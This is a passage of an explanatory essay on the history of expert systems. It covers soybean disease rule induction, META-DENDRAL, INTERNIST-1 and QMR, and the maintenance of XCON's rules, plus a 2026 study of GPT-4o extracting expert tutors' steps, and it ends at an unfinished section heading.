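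Averaging also means that a missing sign lowers the score less when the rule is longer. Downy mildew's score falls by 0.11 if the mildew is on the upper surface of the leaf instead of the lower. Powdery mildew's score falls by 0.26 if the mildew is on the lower surface instead of the upper, mainly because its rule averages fewer crucial signs. This difference comes from how much the pathologists said about each disease, not from the plants.

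The team tried other ways of combining signs, including taking the lowest score, and found that averaging worked best for both sets of rules. It set the minimum score at 0.65 for the expert rules and 0.8 for the learned ones. The two sets therefore differed in form and tuning as well as in origin. If the team used the 340 test cases to make these choices, both sets of results somewhat overstate the rules' accuracy. The 80/20 split was an assumption. A more informative test would have kept the pathologists' conditions and had a program learn the weights from the training cases. Any remaining gap in accuracy would have been better evidence that the pathologists had left something out.

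In 1991, Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham tried to rerun the expert rules on an archived copy of the data. She could not reproduce the published results, even for simple rules, according to her notes, which Bloedorn forwarded to the archive. When she applied her own scoring method, the rules suggested brown spot for all 51 test cases of alternaria leaf spot and all 51 of frog eye leaf spot. These cases and the 52 cases of brown spot make up 45% of the test set. Much of the expert rules' poor performance may therefore come from failing to separate these three diseases.

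A specialist might tell these diseases apart with a microscope, but the chosen descriptors ruled that out. The learned rules used the same descriptors, however, and must have separated most of these cases, so the descriptors did capture useful differences between the diseases, at least in this data.

### What the test could not detect

Edwards also found two rules that contradict each other. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the expert rule requires rainfall to be normal or above, and the learned rule requires it to be normal or below. In the archived test data, rainfall was low in four cases and normal in six, which fits the learned rule. Michalski's group sent her another file with 17 cases of the disease. In that file, rainfall was normal in nine cases and high in eight, which fits the expert rule.

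She could not determine which file was correct. Someone may have entered the rainfall values wrongly, or the cases may come from different seasons. Another descriptor, whether the stems had fallen over, evidently was entered wrongly, since its yes and no answers appear to have been swapped. Either way, a program that learns from one set of records will learn the mistakes and peculiarities in them, and doing so will raise its score on test cases from the same records.

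One condition in one rule has little effect on the overall score, and correcting the contradictions she found barely changed Edwards's results. The 26-point gap is too large to dismiss on these grounds, so it is reasonable to conclude that learning from cases worked much better than this particular way of encoding what pathologists said.

The learned rules could also give correct diagnoses for the wrong reasons. The rule for purple seed stain has two alternative sets of conditions. One includes purple seeds, and the other requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. Presumably few other diseases in the data looked like that. If a new disease damaged seeds without affecting leaves or seed size, the program would confidently diagnose purple seed stain in plants with no purple seeds. A pathologist who read the rule could foresee this error, which the test could not reveal.

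The learned rules also depended on experts more than the comparison suggests. The research team, which included plant pathologists, decided which diseases to distinguish, which questions to ask and which answers to allow. Pathologists supplied the diagnosis for every training case. A score of 97.6% means the program nearly always agreed with the pathologists, not that laboratory tests confirmed the disease. The need for expert diagnoses is a serious limit for overseers of AI systems. If they want to split a judgment into parts because nobody can judge the whole, they will have no reliable judgments of the whole to learn from.

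The number of experts behind the result is also unclear. Michalski and colleagues credit "plant pathologists", while Bratko and Michie refer to a single expert. Another pathologist might have described the leaf spots better. The problem also suited induction, because the list of known diseases was short and most signs were visible. Surgeons would find it harder to reduce the feel of a colonoscope to 35 multiple-choice answers.

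### META-DENDRAL: learning from known molecules

META-DENDRAL, the Stanford program that inferred rules of mass spectrometry, learned from the spectra of molecules whose structures chemists already knew, so it did not need an expert's opinion to supply the correct answers.

The program worked in three stages:

1. It interpreted every reading in every spectrum as a possible break in the molecule, and added up the evidence for each kind of break.
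2. It searched for general rules, starting with the most general one possible, roughly that anything can break off from anything. It added detail about the surrounding atoms step by step, dropped lines of search that had no supporting evidence, and stopped when a rule applied to too few molecules.
3. It tested the surviving rules against evidence that contradicted them. It removed redundant rules, merged those that rested on the same evidence, and made others more specific or more general where this improved them.

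Feigenbaum reports that experts said the program's new rules for ringed molecules were excellent, and that a major chemistry journal published a paper describing them. He gives no error rates, but the publication is better evidence than his group's opinion alone.

META-DENDRAL also recreated some of the chemists' own rules, so those rules held up better than the pathologists' had. One likely reason is that chemists could already state their rules using precise diagrams of atoms and bonds. META-DENDRAL used the same diagrams, which the group had adapted for DENDRAL over several years. Chemists could also restrict the form of the rules it looked for, and it printed a summary of the evidence for and against each rule. A chemist could therefore check a new rule without working out how the program had found it.

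### Rule induction as a product

In the 1980s, companies could buy rule induction software for an ordinary PC. One early product, Expert-Ease, accepted up to about 300 examples and 31 attributes (descriptors). It produced a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. Such programs choose the question that best separates the examples, then repeat this on each resulting group.

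In *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, Bloomfield doubted that learning rules from examples would remove the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. If experts cannot say what their judgment depends on, they may also fail to name the right attributes or choose a representative set of examples. Adding a single example could sometimes produce a substantially different decision tree.

He used ten points on a graph to demonstrate the problem. The task was to say whether each point lay on the line where the two coordinates are equal. Expert-Ease divided the graph into regions labelled "yes" and "no". These regions classified the ten points correctly but missed the obvious rule, so they would misclassify many new points.

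Bratko and Michie replied that a program can only find rules in the vocabulary it has, and that the same is true of people writing rules by hand. Given an attribute for whether the coordinates were equal, the program would have found the rule easily. They are right about the program, but someone who thinks of supplying that attribute already knows the rule. Their reply therefore supports much of Bloomfield's point about who does the difficult work.

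They had a stronger answer about irrelevant attributes. Bloomfield worried that if every patient in the examples had a different age, a program could use age to separate them perfectly, even if age had nothing to do with the disease. Newer programs could detect that an attribute had no real predictive value, provided they had enough cases. An expert who wrongly believed that age mattered could learn from the result.

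Bratko and Michie also claimed that induction had often been far better than interviews in speed, cost and accuracy when an expert and an engineer used it together. They cited industrial, medical and agricultural applications but gave accuracy figures only for the soybean test. They disclosed that Michie was a director of the company that developed Expert-Ease.

D'Agapeyeff, a competing vendor, thought the problem hardly existed. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, he drew on his company's experience with about 2,000 rule bases and wrote that willing experts were seldom inarticulate if someone kept prompting them with cases. In one informal experiment, 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing rules for diagnosing four routine conditions and agreed on drafts that were "far from complete". British Petroleum distributed a program for diagnosing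 burner faults to its 30 refineries. D'Agapeyeff admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

Each vendor was selling the method it found successful, so neither is a neutral judge of which was better. But both had experts respond to specific cases and then correct the results, as PUFF's builders had done. D'Agapeyeff noticed that an error in a running program could prompt an expert to state a rule involving factors the engineer had never heard of.

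Experts could often read the learned rules, and many users of induction required that experts find them intelligible and plausible. Bloomfield objected that a plausible rule may not be the one the expert uses. Experts might approve it because it sounds reasonable, or because they think the engineer wants them to. With induction, the program produces the rules instead of the expert, but someone still has to check whether they are the rules the expert uses or just rules that give the same answers on the cases so far.

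### Explanations drawn from tutors' replies

Unlike the 1980s programs, language models can learn from ordinary conversation without anyone listing attributes first. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could work out how expert maths teachers respond to children's mistakes.

They used 700 tutoring conversations with pupils in the first five years of US primary school. Each ends with a mistake, followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. The researchers who collected the data had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and produced a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each of the last two steps has a list of about ten options.

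Cho and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o 320 conversations, each with both replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote two other versions of the guidance, one without seeing any conversations and one based on the conversations but limited to three steps.

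The researchers then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths. After exclusions, 456 people each responded to five mistakes, most of them with one of these kinds of guidance. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

| Guidance for novices | Expert's score minus novice's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without conversations | 0.48 |
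| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

The conversations helped only when GPT-4o could choose how many steps to write. Those steps closed the gap and did significantly better than the experts' framework. With a three-step limit, GPT-4o's guidance was no better than that framework.

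Nearly all the clear advantage was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The second of the eight steps tells tutors to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60% of the replies written with this guidance opened with something like "Good try". The experts had also mentioned encouragement, but as one option in a long list. The advantage therefore seems to come more from how the guidance was presented than from knowledge the experts could not put into words.

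Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o write replies itself, using different guidance. Replies based on tips from two general teaching websites did not differ significantly in overall score from those based on the eight-step approach. They scored 0.4 and 0.6 points lower on usefulness, though, so the model probably learned something specific to maths tutoring from the conversations. A weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, did worse with its own guidance than with the experts' framework.

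The scoring has some independent support. Another company's model gave similar results, and the scores of eight experienced tutors correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall, though only 0.54 for usefulness. But no child read these replies, so the study cannot show whether they would help children learn more maths.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that the model explains experts. In the test where GPT-4o wrote the replies, those based on the unrestricted steps scored 0.675 points higher than the experts' own. If the scores are right, the steps are good advice, but they may not describe experts well, because the experts' replies evidently differed in ways that affected the scores. The researchers could have tested the explanation by hiding the experts' replies and asking people to predict them from the steps.

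In one conversation, a child says that Mike has ten cookies left after eating three of his four. The expert teacher praises the attempt and suggests drawing four cookies and erasing three. The eight steps include praise and an example that helps the student visualise the problem, but they leave out how the teacher knew that this child needed a picture.

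## INTERNIST-1: where a broad diagnostic program failed

INTERNIST-1, which a team at the University of Pittsburgh started in the early 1970s, covered all of internal medicine, including patients with several diseases at once, whereas MYCIN and PUFF each covered a small part of medicine. In its main test, it did almost as well as the doctors who had treated the patients. Its errors are more informative than its score, because several occurred when the program lacked kinds of knowledge that its builders had no way of writing into it.

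The medical expert was Jack Myers, a former head of the university's medical department, whom other leading clinicians consulted about baffling patients. He worked with Harry Pople, a computer scientist who knew no medicine, on a project that colleagues nicknamed "Jack in the box". Myers recalls in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that he talked Pople through dozens of published cases, explaining at each step what the evidence meant. He compared the experience to psychoanalysis.

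Pople's first program followed these explanations closely. It included anatomy and the mechanisms by which diseases cause symptoms, but it was very slow and often got stuck in loops. Myers concluded that it contained too much detail. A diagnostician knows that the liver lies just under the diaphragm, but in most cases doesn't have to think about it. The team dropped most of the mechanisms and linked symptoms directly to diseases.

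### Disease profiles

INTERNIST-1 had a profile for each disease that listed the findings its patients may have. A finding could be a symptom, a test result or a fact about the patient, such as age. Despite the nickname, most of this came from published research, which Myers insisted on using even though he had a photographic memory, as Miller (2010) explains in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*. A finding went into a profile only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had seen themselves.

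To profile a disease, a contributor, often a medical student, read 50 to 250 papers and listed an average of 85 findings. This took two to four weeks of full-time work. Myers then led a seminar to review the profile. By 1982, the program had over 500 profiles and about 3,550 different findings. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) puts the work at 15 person-years. That seems low, because 500 profiles at two to four weeks each would take roughly 20 to 40 person-years. The figure may leave out some of the volunteers' time. By 2010, Miller estimated that building and maintaining the profiles had taken about 50 person-years.

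The program used three ratings:

- **Evoking strength** (0 to 5) is how strongly a finding suggests a particular disease. A 5 means that the finding occurs only in that disease.
- **Frequency** (1 to 5) is how often patients with the disease have the finding. A 5 means essentially always.
- **Importance** (1 to 5) is how much a finding needs an explanation, whatever the disease. Doctors can usually ignore a 1 but must explain a 5.

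Contributors worked out frequencies from the papers. The program depended most on expert judgment for evoking strengths, which came mainly from Myers and other senior clinicians.

Other people could do the literature work reliably. In the early 1990s, clinical experts at seven sites each wrote a profile of the same disease, kidney abscess, using a software tool and a shared set of 109 articles. Miller reports that the profiles were remarkably similar. One disease is a small sample, and the experts did not have to find the articles themselves, but the result suggests that people other than Jack Myers could check each other's profiles.

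### How the program ranked diagnoses

INTERNIST-1 converted the ratings into points. A disease gained points for each of the patient's findings that it explained, and lost points for each one it didn't explain and for each expected finding the patient lacked.

| Rating | Finding present and explained (evoking strength) | Expected finding absent (frequency) | Finding present but unexplained (importance) |
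|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose someone applied this method to cars, with invented ratings. A car's starter will not turn (importance 5), its headlights are dim (importance 3) and one tyre is flat (importance 4). There is no grinding noise, although about half of cars with a failed starter motor make one (frequency 3).

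| Finding | Flat battery | Failed starter motor | Puncture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starter will not turn | +20 (evoking strength 3) | +10 (evoking strength 2) | −40 |
| Headlights dim | +40 (evoking strength 4) | −10 | −10 |
| Tyre flat | −20 | −20 | +40 (evoking strength 4) |
| No grinding noise | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | −27 | −10 |

The program next identifies which diagnoses compete with the leading one. Two diagnoses compete if together they explain no more than one of them does alone. The battery already explains everything the starter motor explains, so these two compete. A puncture explains the tyre, which the battery doesn't explain, so the car could have both problems.

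The battery leads its only competitor by 67 points. INTERNIST-1 requires a lead of 90 to conclude a diagnosis, slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in only one disease. Because the lead is between 46 and 89, the program asks about findings that would strongly suggest the leading diagnosis. If the battery's voltage is low (evoking strength 4, importance 3), the battery gains 40 points and the starter motor loses 10. The lead is now 117, so the program concludes that the battery is flat. It then sets aside every finding that a flat battery explains and starts again with the tyre. It cannot reverse a conclusion that later evidence contradicts.

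INTERNIST-1 judges the leading diagnosis by how far it is ahead of its competitors, regardless of its own score. This helps when a patient has some of the expected findings but not others. Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, describes a test on 35 children's birth-defect cases in which this method reached the correct diagnosis in 34. A method that required a fixed score reached it in 30, although the differences in errors were not statistically significant. But if a patient's disease has no profile, a poor match can still win because its competitors match even less well.

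### The 1982 test

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each case, an expert reasons aloud about a difficult patient from Massachusetts General Hospital, and a pathologist then reveals the diagnosis. The researchers gave the program only what the expert had been told and did not change its profiles during the test.

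The evaluators reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 for which INTERNIST-1 had profiles of every major diagnosis. These patients had 43 major diagnoses in total, each either confirmed by pathologists or accepted by everyone. A tentative diagnosis counted as correct only if the right disease was at the top of the program's list.

| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
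| Correct, definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong, definite | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, compared with 28 for the clinicians and 35 for the discussants. When it made a definite diagnosis, it was right 17 times out of 22 (77%), about as often as the clinicians (74%) and the discussants (73%). In four of its five definite errors, the discussant was also wrong.

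The choice of cases makes INTERNIST-1 look better than it would have in a hospital. The program was bound to miss at least one major diagnosis in each of the 23 excluded cases. Miller and colleagues estimated that their profiles covered only 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, and the program needs three profiles to fully diagnose a patient with three diseases. The exclusions were fair for a test of the program's reasoning, but they hid gaps in coverage that a doctor using it would run into. Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use.

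### What went wrong

The program's most serious fault in the test was attributing findings to the wrong cause, which it did six times. In one case, it had diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver disease. The patient also had low potassium, which can contribute to this condition. The program's profile of the condition listed low potassium without marking it as a cause or an effect, so the program treated it as explained and never searched for what had lowered it. A car repair program could make the same mistake if its profile of a flat battery included a failed alternator, the part that recharges the battery. It would recommend a new battery, which would soon go flat too.

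Pople gives an example in which one finding depends on another. High pressure in the veins leading to the liver can cause swollen veins in the gullet, which may bleed and make the patient vomit blood. The profile lists both the swollen veins and the vomiting. But the pressure explains the vomiting only if the patient has the swollen veins, and INTERNIST-1 could not check this requirement.

As with MYCIN's rule about alcoholics, a reviewer could check each step and still miss the error, because the patient had vomited blood and the profile included that finding.

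Other errors came from further things that a list of findings cannot express:

- **Anatomy.** In one patient, something was pressing on the stomach. INTERNIST-1 could not distinguish pressure from the pancreas from pressure from the liver, and diagnosed liver cancer when the patient had pancreatitis.
- **Time.** Appendicitis typically starts with pain around the navel, which moves to the lower right within hours, followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel inflammation, might have pain in the lower right and fever for a long time, and later develop pain around the navel. Miller notes that the two descriptions would be identical in INTERNIST-1 except that one said "acute" and the other "chronic".
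- **Severity.** Two failures occurred because the program could not properly represent how low a patient's potassium was or how far an inflammation of the blood vessels had spread.

INTERNIST-1 also worked on one problem at a time. Pople describes a patient with fever, liver and kidney trouble, and recent exposure to small wild animals. He thought most experienced physicians would consider leptospirosis, an infection animals carry, from the start. The program began with narrower problems and had no way to check whether it was working on the right one. Pople had written earlier, in *The Formation of Composite Hypotheses in Diagnostic Problem Solving*, that this approach succeeded in the great majority of cases, but that considering the problems together could prevent some missed diagnoses.

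He thought that choosing the problem was often the hardest part of diagnosis. Once a doctor knows that the patient has one of three diseases, it is fairly routine to work out which one, and many programs could already help with that. Doctors mostly need advice when they don't know which findings belong together. The same difficulty affects decomposition in general. Someone has to choose the subtasks before anyone can check them, and that choice may require the expertise the subtasks were supposed to replace.

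These failures were not mainly due to an expert's inability to explain himself. Pople says that much of the detail about mechanisms had been "compiled out" of the profiles, the phrase others used for MYCIN's rules. MYCIN's physicians may never have used the steps missing from its rules, but Myers had explained aloud many of the steps missing from the profiles, and the first program contained them. The team removed them because the program could not search them efficiently and most cases did not need them. The published exercises were difficult cases, in which the missing steps were more likely to matter.

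### Missing facts and missing relations

Some of INTERNIST-1's brittleness came from missing facts. If a disease's profile left out a finding that the disease can cause, the program counted that finding against the disease in any patient who had it. Myers found such omissions by running more cases. When the program got a diagnosis wrong, he looked for a gap and filled it if the literature supported the change, usually by adding a line. The team ran about 2,000 cases over two decades, and reran a set of textbook cases every two or three years to check that corrections had not caused new errors. Miller estimates that only 1% to 3% of a typical disease's known findings changed each year, which made this upkeep manageable.

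Adding lines could not fix the appendicitis problem, because profiles had no way to record that one finding came before another. Myers could build time into individual findings, such as a blood transfusion two to six months before hepatitis B. But the 3,550 findings form about 6.3 million pairs, and even if the order mattered in very few of them, each of those pairs would need its own entry. A general solution required a new way of writing profiles, a program that could use it, and another review of every disease.

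The team did sometimes add a new kind of relation. Diseases that affect many organs, such as lupus, had an unfair advantage because their long profiles explained so many findings. The team split lupus into separate profiles for the kidneys, the brain and so on, and linked them with a new type of relation. This was practical because it affected only some of the diseases.

Pople's planned successor, CADUCEUS, would have represented causes, time, anatomy and severity throughout. Building it also required finding out how each disease develops, which researchers seldom published in a consistent form. Myers eventually said that he had spent a person-decade on the profiles and did not have "another person-century" left for Pople's new ones.

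In 1984, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat started a much larger project, called Cyc, to write down the common knowledge that people fall back on when their expertise runs out. He believed that programs were brittle because they lacked this knowledge. Cyc grew to about 30 million statements and rules and took around $200 million and 2,000 person-years, twenty times the 100 person-years that Myers had declined to spend. Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading and doing its own experiments. By 2025, there was no sign that this had happened. Its known commercial uses relied on ordinary expert-system and data-management methods, and it was never tested on public benchmarks, so there is little evidence that its knowledge made it less brittle than other programs.

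### QMR: returning the judgment to the doctor

Miller and Myers chose an easier solution, which was to keep the profiles and give the hardest part of the diagnosis back to the doctor. An INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, and Miller had come to think that most doctors kept some diagnostic ability in difficult cases. Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which he developed for personal computers in the 1980s, was mainly a reference tool. A doctor could ask which diseases resembled gout, or which findings best confirmed suspected lupus.

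QMR could also suggest diagnoses for a few findings that the doctor considered important. For a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell level, it listed 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. The doctor had already decided that these findings belonged together, which had been difficult for INTERNIST-1. The profiles still didn't include the order of events, but doctors could use their own knowledge of that order to reject suggestions.

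A company began selling QMR in 1990. Sales later faltered, which Miller attributes to poor user training, and QMR is no longer on the market.

*Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR with three other commercial programs, Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients, and each program produced a ranked list of diagnoses. No program did best on every measure. The journal's accompanying editorial, Kassirer's *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (1994), gave the programs a C. *Relationships among performance scores of four diagnostic decision support systems* (Berner, Jackson and Algina, 1996) reports that one of the scores recorded whether the program's knowledge base contained the disease. The selection of cases in 1982 had hidden the problem of diseases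 missing from the knowledge base.

In another test, two physicians who were familiar with QMR but not expert in it entered information from the charts of 154 patients whose diagnoses had since been proven. One obtained the correct diagnosis in 40% of cases and the other in 36%.

A tool can miss many diagnoses and still help a doctor who would have missed different ones. Friedman (1999) tested this with 216 doctors and final-year medical students, who each considered nine cases, first alone and then with either QMR or Iliad. Their lists of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 39.5% of cases before they used the program and 45.4% afterwards. Some of this modest gain may have come from thinking about the case a second time.

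## XCON: a rule base that changed by half every year

INTERNIST-1's profiles were manageable partly because the known findings of a disease change slowly. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to plan the assembly of its computers, covered a much less stable subject, and its maintainers changed about half of its rules every year. The program performed well enough for Digital to keep using it, so its history is mostly about maintenance.

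### Configuring a computer to order

Digital let customers choose their computer's parts from a long list, and most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. An order might include disk drives but leave out a cable or cabinet they needed. Someone had to add whatever was missing, decide where every part would go, and draw diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. Digital had failed several times to write a conventional program for this job. In December 1978, it turned to John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He called his program R1, and the production version became known as XCON.

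*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how the program configured one model of computer, the VAX-11/780. The VAX had about 420 possible parts, and a configurer needed to know roughly eight facts about each, such as its voltage. Much of the knowledge about which parts could go together was not written down.

The job suited rules partly because individual constraints were small and definite. For example, one kind of connection could take at most eight disk drives and main tape drives. A constraint like this either holds or doesn't, so R1 needed no certainty factors and avoided MYCIN's problem of counting the same evidence twice. It also helped that experts already divided the job into subtasks, which R1 followed closely.

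| Subtask | Rules in R1, 1980 |
|---|---|
| Find and fix major problems with the order | 196 |
| Fill the processor cabinets | 87 |
| Put boxes in the expansion cabinets and circuit boards in the boxes | 256 |
| Assign connection panels | 30 |
| Lay out the equipment on the floor | 61 |
| Choose the cables | 36 |

Another 106 rules produced the diagrams, for a total of 772.

The most important reason was that R1 could make decisions in an order that never forced it to undo an earlier one. For instance, it assigned boxes to cabinets before putting boards in the boxes, because the boxes' positions determined the length of the connection between them, and that length limited where boards could go. People, especially novices, often made decisions in the wrong order and had to redo them.

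If each step is correct given the earlier steps, and no later step can invalidate it, the whole result is correct. Placing circuit boards was the one part of the job that lacked this property. The boards had a preferred sequence, some departures from it were acceptable, and space was limited. R1 could place each board legally and still run out of room for the last one. It would then relax the sequence or add a box, and start placing the boards again. In a sample of 20 orders, two needed more than one attempt.

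### Exceptions that experts did not mention

McDermott spent a few days at Digital learning the basics and studied two manuals. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*](1981), says that the first version had about 250 rules, took three person-months to build, and configured simple orders correctly. He guessed that it contained about half of the knowledge it needed. By September 1979, the program had about 750 rules. Some of the new rules covered types of part that the first version had not attempted, and many others dealt with exceptions. New products do not explain the growth, because Digital's list of parts had hardly changed.

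Experts could easily name the subtasks and their order. Within a subtask, their advice usually took the form "do this, unless". When McDermott pressed them for the exceptions, they typically assured him he had heard everything relevant. But when they saw R1's diagrams, they would look at him "strangely" and ask how the program could have done that. Most of the missing conditions seemed obvious once someone explained them. McDermott thought experts had trouble recalling the conditions for an action when he described only the action.

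PUFF's expert and the surgeons also gave more complete accounts when they had something specific to respond to. McDermott could usually correct R1 by copying the rule that had caused the error and adding a condition to the copy to cover the exception. The experts' accounts of two subtasks were more seriously incomplete. They swore that they had told him everything about these, so he wrote them as conventional code, which he later replaced with about 25 rules.

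In October and November 1979, six experts examined R1's output for 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that human configurers did not normally work out. McDermott corrected the rules, and Digital began using R1 regularly in January 1980. By April, experts had examined more than 300 further orders and found nine configurations unacceptable.

A test on 50 orders could do little to check the rules for unusual orders. In McDermott's sample of 20 orders, about a third of the rules applied to every order and another third to none. He suspected that very few rules would go unused over 200 orders, but a rule used only once or twice has still had little testing.

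### Growth in the factory

The figures were much worse from May to the end of 1980, when Digital's factories filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders R1 processed. Digital had expected at least 90% of the configurations to be correct.

The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong descriptions of parts, wrong rules, missing rules, data entry errors, and misunderstandings by the person reporting the problem. Wrong or missing rules therefore affected roughly 16% of orders, and wrong descriptions of parts about 8%. McDermott attributes the poor results to the fact that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Three other changes may have contributed: his group had just rewritten the program, more factories had started using it, and the average order had become more complex.

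In 1980, McDermott named the ease of refining and extending rules as one of R1's two main lessons. A year later, he qualified this. A program like R1 has to grow piece by piece, because experts supply missing knowledge only when they see mistakes, but this leaves the rules tangled and hard for a maintainer to understand. His group expected rewriting R1 to make clear what knowledge it had. The rewrite took four person-months and cut the program from about 750 rules to 500, even though the new version could do slightly more. The group removed about 150 rules because they were redundant, because one general rule could replace several, or because there was a simpler way to do something.

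R1 then grew to about 850 rules by December 1980:

| Reason for adding rules | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Configuring incomplete orders without adding the missing parts | 50 |
| Following special instructions from particular customers | 100 |
| Arranging equipment in the customer's room | 100 |
| Supplying missing knowledge that the problem reports had revealed | 100 |

The first row came from a complaint that surprised McDermott. One of the main reasons for building R1 was to add missing parts to orders, and about 20% of orders needed this. But when a factory received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so R1's diagrams showed a machine that nobody was going to build yet. Even when the rules about parts were correct, the answer could be unhelpful, because no expert had explained what the factory did with incomplete orders.

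Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON reached 6,200 rules over seven years, with about 50% changing every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 each working day. They considered its performance satisfactory but said it was becoming harder to change.

Claims about XCON's accuracy and value are harder to assess. A university teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, says that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95% to 98% accuracy, and saved Digital an estimated $25 million a year. It doesn't define accuracy or say who made the estimate. The savings may not account for the cost of maintenance, which was considerable. In 1980, Digital had already planned a group of 12 people for R1, and newcomers to the programming language took about three months to become proficient.

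### How a new rule can break an old one

R1's inference engine repeatedly finds the rules that match the current facts and applies one of them. Several rules often match at once. If one uses all the facts another uses, plus at least one more, the engine applies the more specific rule first. R1's special cases depended on this order.

Here are three rules for connecting power. The first two are simplified from R1's, and the fan rule is invented:

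- General rule: IF a module has no power supply AND a power supply is available, THEN connect the power supply to the module.
- Adaptor rule: IF an adaptor has no power supply AND a power supply is available AND a regulator is available, THEN connect the power supply and the regulator to the adaptor.
- Fan rule: IF a module in the top slot has no power supply AND a power supply is available AND a fan is available, THEN connect the power supply and the fan to the module.

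An adaptor is a kind of module, so with only the first two rules, both match it. The engine applies the adaptor rule because that rule uses one more fact. The adaptor gets its regulator and now has a power supply, so neither rule matches any longer and the engine moves on to other modules.

Suppose Digital then introduces a cabinet whose top slot gets hot, and a maintainer adds the fan rule. The rule works for a memory module in the top slot, but an adaptor there matches all three rules. The adaptor rule uses a regulator and the fan rule uses a fan, so neither is a more specific version of the other, and the engine has to choose in some other way. If it chooses the fan rule, the adaptor gets a power supply and a fan. The adaptor rule then stops matching, so the adaptor never gets a regulator.

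Nobody has edited the adaptor rule, and a hardware expert who read the three rules separately would probably approve all of them. The problem is that the condition "has no power supply" both describes the module and marks it as not yet dealt with. The second use is control knowledge, meaning knowledge about what to do when, and it isn't explicit in any of the rules. MYCIN's rules similarly left strategy implicit in the order of their conditions.

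The maintainer could add a rule for adaptors in the top slot, but each new accessory would create more combinations, and with three accessories a module could need any of eight. A better repair would be to connect the power supply first and have separate rules add the regulator and the fan afterwards. But the maintainer has to understand how the old rules work together to see this, which is harder than knowing that top slots get hot.

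R1 also relied on specificity to end a subtask. Each subtask had a rule whose only condition was that the subtask was the current one. Every other rule for the subtask was more specific, so this rule applied last and closed the subtask. Its text did not include the condition that all other work be finished, so a maintainer could understand it only by knowing how the engine chose among rules.

The division into subtasks did limit the damage. A rule could apply only during its own subtask, and the average subtask, counting the smaller ones within the six in the table, had about eight rules. McDermott found in 1980 that harmful side effects were rare and usually confined to the subtask he had changed. But the program then had 772 rules, most of which he had written, so his experience is weak evidence of what someone else would find with 6,200.

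### Inheriting another person's rules

A ground system for the Hubble Space Telescope shows more clearly what a new maintainer faced. It translated astronomers' descriptions of their observations into the details needed for scheduling, and its rules were in OPS5, the language of R1's 1980 rewrite. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) say in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* that eight months after the system went into operation, its original developer handed it over to a colleague with little previous exposure to the project.

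The developer had grouped the rules into files by purpose. This gave newcomers examples to copy but did not show what else a new rule might affect. For instance, one rule recorded that the telescope could combine two exposures, and another deleted this record if the first exposure served to find the target. A new rule that also deletes such records may affect every rule that uses them, even though the text of those rules stays the same.

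Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed linking two rules whenever one could create or delete a fact that the other used. Before changing a rule, a maintainer could follow its links to see what to check. They would measure how entangled the whole rule base was by dividing the number of links by the square of the number of rules. That square is about 600,000 for 772 rules and over 38 million for 6,200.

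The method can only show which rules a change might affect, because the actual effect depends on the data. Lindenmayer and colleagues had not yet built the tool, so they could not report whether it saved maintainers any work. Their proposal helps explain why a single change can require more checking as the rule base grows.

### RIME and AT&T's configurator

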